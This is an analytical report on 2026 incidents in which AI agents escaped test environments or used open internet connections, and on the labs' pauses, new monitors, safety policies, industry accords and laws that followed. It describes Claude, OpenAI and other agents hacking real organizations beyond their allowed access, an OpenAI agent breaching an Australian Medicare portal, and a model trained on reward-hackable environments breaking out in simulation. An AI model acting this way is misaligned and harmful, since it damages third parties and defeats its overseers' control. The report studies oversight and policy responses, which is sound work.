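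Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In each, Claude was doing a hacking exercise and had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected. Claude gained access to the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it put harmful software online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything.

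Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have missed all of them more often than not. A lab that spot-checked its records after OpenAI's disclosure could easily have concluded in good faith that it had no problem.

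Even Anthropic's search was incomplete. To save time, the company had AI agents search the transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It later reported finding a fourth incident, from January 2026, in those runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company eventually searched far more widely. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved Anthropic's internal review before the outside reviewers had reported anything.

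OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, whereas Anthropic's Claude used a connection that should not have been open. Anthropic would therefore have found nothing if it had searched only for an exact repeat of OpenAI's accident.

### One testing firm and three labs

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular. Other labs also used Irregular, and its problem became known within two weeks.

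| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its review |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during its tests |
| August 4 | OpenAI makes this public |
| August 5 | Meta says that one of its models hacked another company during a test |

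OpenAI probably learned of this further incident because a competitor had reacted to its first one. Irregular contacted OpenAI just two days after hearing from Anthropic, though it might have found the fault anyway. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that attacked a real website because it happened to have the same name as a fictional target in the exercise. Anthropic described the same kind of coincidence in one of its own incidents.

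Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Fortune (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular.

Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards. Its role resembles that of the company whose faulty parachute grounded Swiss Post's drones, since one supplier's mistake affected several customers. If the hacks that three labs reported within two weeks came from the same badly configured tests, the reports are not independent, and they are weaker evidence that all frontier models are dangerous than they appear. The labs were also partly at fault. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have checked the connections beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran.

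The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had a separate set of incidents. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began a test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. On July 28, it noticed that agents had gone beyond the test's limits, stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 such events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two and another lab's models for the rest. Anthropic has said that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in the institute's testing.

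### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the first day of its review, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. On August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had also paused outside firms' hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

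During the halts, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model seems to be trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It added a similar monitor to its higher-risk training. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into better-isolated environments and required outside testers to adopt new practices, including checking the isolation before every test. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

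Anthropic also tried to reproduce the competitor's accident. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments, where earlier models had cheated to earn rewards or could have, and then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face break-in. The model tended to break out and attack other simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. No real computers were at risk, because another AI model simulated the responses to the tested models' actions. Anthropic designed the experiment, so the favorable comparison deserves some caution. It is still a rare public example of a company testing its own products in a recreation of a competitor's accident.

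Some of the changes in the August post were unrelated to the summer's incidents. In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those environments. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes the engineers' move alongside the summer pauses, which could lead readers to think it was part of the same response.

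Anthropic did not announce its training pause while it was under way. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause had very probably begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31. The company may have meant only that its models' growing abilities did not require a halt, but a reader that day would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was not pausing anything.

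### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. On September 20, an agent that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot during a test. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and said it was pausing training of its most advanced models again. It had already admitted to dozens of other incidents since July, as Kahn reports, but this was the first to happen after it tightened its controls.

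The harm seems to have been small compared with the attack on Hugging Face. Kahn adds that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the same weekend. OpenAI had not answered questions about this by September 26.

This time, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and then having testers attack the system again. The pause lasted about 11 days. On November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman remarked that it had set OpenAI back against its competitors.

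The cost to OpenAI may have been lower than 11 lost days of training would suggest. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan earlier in September because it was short of computing power. If it could use the idle research computers to serve paying customers, it recovered some of the loss.

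The first pause did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI had spent heavily on controls that addressed the suspected cause, but an agent still got out within a month. OpenAI did report the new incident within five days.

### Labs that announced no pause

Google DeepMind and xAI do not seem to have published a review of their past tests or announced a pause in response to either OpenAI incident. Anthropic was only the second leading lab to have revealed a pause when *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described it on September 2. Some Google DeepMind employees had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development, but that was not a company decision to stop any work.

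It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind or xAI had an incident to report. Axios wrote in August that every major lab had reported one, while ABC News named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Either lab may have searched its transcripts privately and found nothing. A short statement of how many runs it had searched, and how, would have helped competitors and taken little effort to write.

Meta disclosed its incident but does not seem to have announced a pause or a wider search. It publicly attributed the error to its testing partner, which may be accurate but leaves open whether its models had also reached the internet in tests Meta ran itself. Anthropic had urged other labs on July 30 to conduct reviews like its own, but none published one on a comparable scale.

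Frontier Security, an American research firm, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, had got around the limits of a test environment and reached information outside it. Moonshot did not disclose the incident itself, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that the company did not immediately comment. Kimi K3 was already publicly available, so a training pause would not have affected its users.

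### A delay that no incident prompted

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the decision was not a response to any particular incident or concern. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, or how well they act as humans intend, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

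The delay came two months after OpenAI's second pause, and the year's incidents in general may have contributed to it. But counting it as a reaction to a competitor's accident would contradict Amodei's explanation. The delay also postponed the first stage of building a new model, whereas the summer pauses affected existing models that could take actions.

### The six tests

The table applies the six tests for telling a reassessment from a signal. It leaves out Meta and Moonshot because neither announced a halt.

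| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted by | Its own incident, then concern about Astra | OpenAI's incident, then its own | Its own incident | No particular incident |
| Stated question | Whether it could contain and monitor its models | Whether Claude had reached the internet from sealed tests | Whether it had closed a gap in its network controls | Broad: whether its safety work was good enough |
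| Link to suspected cause | Direct | Direct | Direct | None claimed |
| Cost | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, longer for the largest run | Several weeks of higher-risk training | About 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Condition for resuming | Announced only for the largest run, and in general terms | Explained afterward | Specific and announced during the pause | Enough progress by January |
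| Published finding | Its own report and an outside one | Three incidents, later a fourth | A technical report on the incident | None yet |
| Lasting change | Wider monitoring and stronger isolation | New monitors and rules for outside testers | Unclear | Too early to tell |

Anthropic's review best meets the first two tests, because Anthropic used it to examine a precise question about its own models that a competitor's accident had raised. OpenAI's September pause has the clearest condition for resuming. Anthropic's November delay may prove the most expensive of the four, but it is the hardest to judge because outsiders cannot tell what result would make Anthropic wait beyond January.

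By these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic did better in the summer than Toyota or Nvidia had in 2018. This is partly because both AI companies had their own incidents to explain, so they had more to find and more people demanding answers.

### Did any lab pause as a peer?

No halt in 2026 is a clear example of a peer pause. OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. Anthropic's first halt came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the order of events on July 23 suggests that it wasn't a peer pause either. Anthropic began searching its transcripts while its tests were still running, and stopped the tests only when it found a problem. If it had found none, it would probably have kept testing.

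Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to OpenAI's accident. Anthropic's own incidents had happened in tests built by an outside firm, so it could have fixed those tests and let training continue. But it also wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had shown the need to strengthen the test environments. OpenAI's accident therefore probably made Anthropic's response broader, although Anthropic put its own incidents first in its explanation.

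Irregular's tests had involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so by early August Google DeepMind and xAI were the most obvious American labs without a publicly identified incident. Neither announced a halt. The September incident was a simpler case because it didn't involve a shared testing firm, but again no other lab seems to have paused in response.

Anthropic responded by reviewing old records of its own testing, which was probably more useful than a pause would have been. The review uncovered the open connections. If Anthropic had only stopped testing for two weeks and then resumed, it would not have found them or informed the affected organizations.

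### Caution or competition?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses as a good first step. He told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. The timing supports his view, since OpenAI announced its first pause after it had ended, and Anthropic announced its own when most of the work had resumed. A competitor deciding in early August whether to slow down could not have learned from public sources that OpenAI already had. Each lab delayed its own work without giving the others much reason to do the same.

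Altman seems to have recognized the problem. In August he said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the field worked toward shared standards. Siddiqui reports that in September he talked with employees about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

Nolan also suggests, less flatteringly, that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look more concerned about safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers would leave. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Anthropic's July report fits this view in places. In it, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed several ways its own incidents differed, including that it had discovered them itself and that its models had not needed to break out of anything.

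But a company that mainly wanted credit for pausing would probably have announced the pause when it began. Anthropic did not correct the August 19 report, which presented OpenAI as the lab that had "blinked." It also risked hurting its image by disclosing hacks that most of the victims had not noticed, shortly before asking investigators and investors to trust it. A more self-interested explanation for the disclosure is that Irregular and the affected organizations already knew about the hacks, so the story might have come out anyway. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to reveal serious problems before the sale.

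The share offering cannot explain the November delay in the same way, because Anthropic had already raised $81 billion and begun trading on November 19, 11 days before Amodei's announcement. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this does not show that investors rewarded caution. The figure is not adjusted for the wider market, and less than two weeks of trading is too short a record to estimate the shares' expected return. If later announcements brought similar gains, pausing would cost any listed lab less, and a pause would be weaker evidence that the lab had serious doubts about its own models.

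The labs most likely paused over the summer in response to their own failures, then presented the pauses as favorably as they could. Both companies found faults and worked to fix them, so the case that the pauses were only for show is weak. The case that one lab's accident is enough to make an uninvolved competitor stop is even weaker.

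## What did the 2026 AI incidents cost labs that were not involved?

Google DeepMind and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) announced no pause in the summer of 2026, but other labs' accidents could still harm them. New laws were the clearest threat, because the main proposals in the United States and Australia would cover every frontier lab. Investors seem to have been much less worried, and put a record sum into Anthropic that November.

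### Which labs were uninvolved?

Whether a lab counts as uninvolved depends on the incident. Anthropic had no part in the most politically damaging one, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. But Anthropic's own models had also hacked real organizations, and the Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) attributes global unease about AI to hacking incidents at both companies. People who distrusted Anthropic that fall therefore had reasons that did not depend on OpenAI.

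Google DeepMind and xAI are better candidates for labs that were not involved, though their lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that they had none. OpenAI found the Australian breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic also found its incidents by searching old transcripts. Both labs that described a large search found incidents, so a legislator who suspected the same weakness at Google DeepMind could well have been right.

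### Australia after the Medicare breach

Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

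OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later, Information Age reports.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of OpenAI's Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On November 10 he announced a new regulator and mandatory standards, which every frontier lab would have to meet to do business in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and quickly notify the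 government of incidents, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's breach doesn't fully explain these plans. The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026) notes that the government was already toughening its stance on AI. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* describes a plan for a legal duty of care on AI companies, which was public by August, about a month before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. The duty to report incidents is easier to trace to OpenAI, because it directly addresses the company's late warning. That duty should cost a lab with few incidents very little, but independent evaluation and security controls would cost every lab something, regardless of its record.

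The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to the criminal law. One suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. It would apply to every lab, but only a lab whose model did harm could be convicted. The others would mostly pay for lawyers and records showing they had taken reasonable steps.

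The breach also led to closer scrutiny of data center approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Competitors planning to build data centers in Australia might therefore wait longer for permits.

### Bills in Congress

On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a safety bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Every frontier developer would have had to adopt a safety plan and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.

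The 45-day wait would probably have been the most noticeable cost for a lab with no incidents. In November, Dario Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial" and said US companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to the Associated Press. Waiting 45 days would use up an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. But labs could have kept training their next models in the meantime, so the delays would not have added up from one release to the next. American competitors would have faced the same rule, so none of them would have lost ground to the others. A lab that already tested its finished models for six weeks might have lost no time.

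The bill also set a 30-day deadline for reporting safety and security incidents, shortened to 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. OpenAI had documented the breach at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian government. If the 30 days ran from discovery, a warning about as slow as that email, which angered Albanese, could have met the normal deadline.

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He wanted a federal law that also dealt with the "patchwork" of state laws, and was working on his own bill with two other senators. A draft under negotiation in the Senate earlier that month would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws, which could have saved labs money,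 but the bipartisan talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further by forcing a pause and making the most advanced AI illegal. This would have hurt uninvolved labs far more than any other proposal, because it would have stopped their main work. It was also probably the least likely to pass, since the Senate would not take up even a bill that Warner described as "pared down as possible".

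| Proposal | Status | Who would bear the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warner's AI Safety Board | Blocked on September 29 | All frontier developers |
| Senate draft with a duty of care | Talks stalled in late September | AI companies generally, and most heavily any whose model the government blocked |
| Sanders' pause and ban | Proposed | All labs building the most advanced AI |
| Australian regulator and standards | Legislation planned for 2027 | All frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
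| Australian "failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration | Mainly a company whose model did harm |

When officials traced earlier accidents to one company's failure, they often restricted only that company. In 2026 they knew that OpenAI's agent had entered the Medicare portal, but the main proposals still covered other labs too. One likely reason is that neither country licensed frontier labs. California could stop Cruise alone in 2023 because Cruise held its own permits, whereas OpenAI had no comparable permit to lose. Some Australian experts called for prosecuting OpenAI, which would also have singled it out, but it wasn't clear that the company had broken the law.

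Most of the expected costs to uninvolved labs had therefore not yet occurred. Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary statement of responsibilities on the day Cruz blocked the bill, but it was not a law.

New rules might even help some labs. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suggested that the labs' calls for a slower pace could be an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning getting rules that protect established companies. Amodei has asked for mandatory testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies. A large lab that already pays for such work would lose little from a law requiring it, while a smaller competitor might struggle to afford it. But a lab could also support such a law because it thinks the risks are real.

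### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's share offering is the most direct evidence of how investors reacted. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but got $83 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The $5 above the top of that range brought in about $4.8 billion. The offering raised a record $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The company's shares rose 17% on the first day of trading (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*).

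This suggests that the summer's incidents had not frightened investors away from AI labs. The evidence is stronger because Anthropic had incidents of its own, so investors had more reason to lower its valuation than that of a lab with none.

But the incidents could still have caused Anthropic a smaller loss, despite its high share price. After Three Mile Island, US utilities that relied heavily on nuclear power lost an average of 6.6% of their value. If investors had reduced Anthropic's value by the same proportion, its shares would have been worth about $89 without the incidents, and the company would have lost roughly $106 billion in value. Even with that loss, the offering would have set a record. Ortutay reports that some investors worried about anti-AI feeling among the public and a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. Both worries could have lowered the price somewhat.

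OpenAI decided in September not to sell shares to the public in 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If this was the real reason, the incidents delayed OpenAI's access to the kind of money Anthropic raised two months later. Altman had other possible reasons to wait, including the state of the market, and a safety explanation was flattering. In either case, OpenAI was a lab at fault, so the delay is not an example of a cost to an uninvolved lab.

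OpenAI's delay may have helped Anthropic, since investors who wanted shares in a leading AI lab could not buy OpenAI's instead. Any such competitive effect was probably modest, because Anthropic was already preparing its offering before OpenAI postponed, and large investors can buy shares in more than one AI company.

### Why July's share prices are hard to use

An event study of the Hugging Face break-in could not include OpenAI or Anthropic, the two labs at the center of the story, because neither was publicly listed in July. xAI's parent, SpaceX, had listed only in June, so it lacked the trading history the method needs. SpaceX is also so large that, at its November value of about $1.9 trillion, a $10 billion loss at xAI would move its shares by only about 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has a long trading history but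 also earns most of its money from other businesses.

The timing of the news offers a test of why competitors' shares might fall. The public learned of the break-in on July 16, but not whose agent was responsible until July 21. If investors sell competitors' shares because they can't tell who is at fault, the shares of other labs' parent companies should have fallen after the first announcement and partly recovered after the second. If investors instead feared that all agents had the same weakness, or that new rules would follow, there would be little reason for a recovery. Computer security companies' shares could have risen on both dates, because customers who fear AI agents may buy more protection.

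A researcher could run this test with ordinary price data, but the result might well be inconclusive because only two or three labs have suitable parent companies.

### Customers, insurers and the public

Proposed laws and share prices don't show whether businesses restricted AI agents or whether insurers raised their prices. Customers who switched from OpenAI's agents to Anthropic's would help a competitor, while a ban on all AI agents would hurt every lab. Total sales wouldn't show which had happened, because agents are only one part of what labs sell and demand for AI was growing quickly anyway.

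In September, OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan, which suggests that customers had not abandoned even the company at fault. But these subscribers were not necessarily the cautious corporate customers who would worry most about a rogue agent.

An insurer could spread the cost to labs that were not involved. If it excluded damage by AI agents from its ordinary policies, businesses using Google's agents would lose cover along with those using OpenAI's. But if it charged more for particular models instead, a lab with a good record might gain customers. Comparing the wording of policies before and after July would therefore reveal more about the effect on other labs than comparing average premiums.

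Public opinion seems to have worsened. Roll Call describes growing public skepticism about AI, and Ortutay describes growing hostility. Neither gives a survey result that could separate the effect of the summer's incidents from a longer decline. The best evidence would be a survey that asked the same question in June and August and named individual labs. A question about "AI" in general, like one about self-driving cars in general, can't show whether people distinguish between companies.

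### Suppliers and staff

The clearest supplier link between labs was Irregular, whose halted tests had involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All three had incidents of their own, but the halt could also have hurt an uninvolved lab if Irregular worked for one.

Resignations could also hurt labs that were not involved in the incidents. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) notes that AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns. A competitor gains when a researcher moves there from another lab, but a researcher who leaves the field, or publicly warns others against joining it, makes hiring harder for every lab. The resignations also put political pressure on all labs, including those that lost no staff.

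### Too many causes at once

The incidents were only part of what moved Congress. On September 12, Amodei published an essay warning that rogue agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. Within hours, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed his call for slower development (Berkowitz). Data centers were already unpopular, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. In the following days, two senators from different parties pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), and some House Democrats asked to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

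This burst of activity came about eight weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, so the essay and the election were probably more immediate causes. But the delay is only weak evidence against the incidents' influence, because Congress is usually away in August. The incidents were also clearly part of the debate. Senator Andy Kim cited companies' recent disclosures when he spoke for Warner's bill, and the essay's warning about rogue agents would have been easier to dismiss in June.

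Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that by the beginning of October, AI companies were preparing for Democrats to control Congress. If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, Google DeepMind and xAI will bear some of its cost, and it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to OpenAI's agents and how much to the election.

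## What have AI labs promised to do when another lab has an incident?

No frontier lab has publicly promised to pause its work because another lab had an incident. Six companies have voluntarily agreed to share safety information, and a European code of practice can require a lab that signed it to check itself after an incident involving a similar model. Nearly all the other promises in force in December 2026 concern a lab's own models.

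Under a full set of promises, the lab that had the incident would tell the others what went wrong, and the others would check their own systems and perhaps pause while they did. Anthropic checked its own systems in July, but it cited OpenAI's disclosure as the reason, not an earlier commitment.

### Policies that mention competitors

Since 2023, AI companies have published policies on how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies as they stood that December. Most set thresholds, such as a model being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and require the company to add safeguards before releasing a model that tests show has reached one. Eight of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, also have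 conditions for halting development. xAI's policy has conditions for halting a release but not development, and it describes procedures the company "may utilize."

METR found nine elements that many of the AI labs' safety policies share, and none of them is a response to another company's accident. Where the policies mention other developers, they mostly let a company relax its safeguards.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has the most detailed clause of this kind. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first has to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

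Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought all labs should do. Under the new version, whether Anthropic would delay development depended partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors.

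Google DeepMind's framework says that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether Google adopts them may depend on what others do. What Meta's policy requires can also depend on competitors, because its thresholds are based on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A model that only matched what a competitor had already released might not reach them.

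The argument for these clauses is reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competitor's unguarded model already creates a 5% chance of a serious attack each year, and a second unguarded model would raise it to 5.5%. The second company can prevent only half a percentage point of risk by not releasing its model unguarded, and it may lose customers to the competitor if it holds back. But if every lab reasons this way, they will all lower their safeguards to match the least careful lab.

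The policies discuss competitors' careless releases at some length, since these change how much good a lab can do by being careful. They hardly address a competitor's accident, which is different because it may reveal a danger in the lab's own systems.

### What labs have agreed to tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main arrangement for passing on warnings. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in the pilot, but not xAI.

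The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously

A lab whose agents had broken out of a test could probably share the news under the third heading. A badly configured test, like those the testing firm Irregular ran for several labs, fits less well, because the flaw was in the test's internet connection and not in any model. OpenAI received the warning about those tests from Irregular itself. The labs might also have used the Forum privately, but neither company's public account describes any role for it.

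Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information shared under the agreement only for safety and security, which includes looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The agreement therefore permits the kind of check that Anthropic made in July, but the Forum describes no duty to make one or to pause. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no example, so it is hard to tell how much members learn from sharing that they would not learn from the news.

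The Forum has a good reason to keep the exchange confidential. It argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to lawsuits, penalties or formal reporting duties. US nuclear operators made the same choice when their institute, INPO, kept its plant ratings secret. But INPO also inspects its members, and the Forum's agreement does not seem to provide for anyone to visit a lab and ask how it responded to a warning.

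News reports in September 2026 also described a collaboration among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Regular contact could help the companies warn each other faster, but it doesn't oblige any of them to act on a warning unless they agree to do so.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary statement released the day Senator Cruz blocked Warner's safety bill. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The Forum's pilot did not include xAI.

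webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
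2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer plainly responds to the summer's hacks. All four are ways for a company to check itself, and a company that followed them closely might have found an open internet connection before its models did. But an accident at another company doesn't trigger any of them. An auditor who had read about the Hugging Face break-in could look for the same fault elsewhere, but the accord doesn't require it.

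The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They could discuss one another's accidents at these meetings, but webindia123 mentions no duty to disclose them.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

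Basu also describes a New York Times report, published the same afternoon, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people doing roughly the second layer's job and did not listen to them. The fourth layer might help, because it gives the internal team a way to reach the board.

Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Officials this senior could put pressure on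 a lab, but the accord gives them no power to penalize one.

### What the law requires after an incident

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

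The definition of an incident is narrow. An event counts if someone is killed or injured because a person tampered with or stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or because the developer lost control of the model. It also counts if a catastrophic risk results in more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the last criterion could plausibly have applied, and a lawyer could argue either way.

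Other labs would not normally see a report. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, although the state may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary. A competitor could learn from it, perhaps a year after the event, that another lab's model had deceived its developer, but it probably wouldn't learn enough to look for the same fault.

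New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to report an incident to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the events of July much better than California's definition does. These reports are confidential too.

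All three laws require a lab to report its own incidents to a government, but none requires the government to warn other labs. Gene therapy researchers had a similar problem in 1999, although they could look to the NIH for warnings.

The European code goes further than the American laws. A company that signs it must reassess its safety policy at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the policy is no longer adequate. One example the code gives is a serious incident or near miss involving "similar models" that suggests the risks of the company's own models are unacceptable. The company must then examine whether the policy is adequate and whether it has been following the policy, and give the result to the AI Office.
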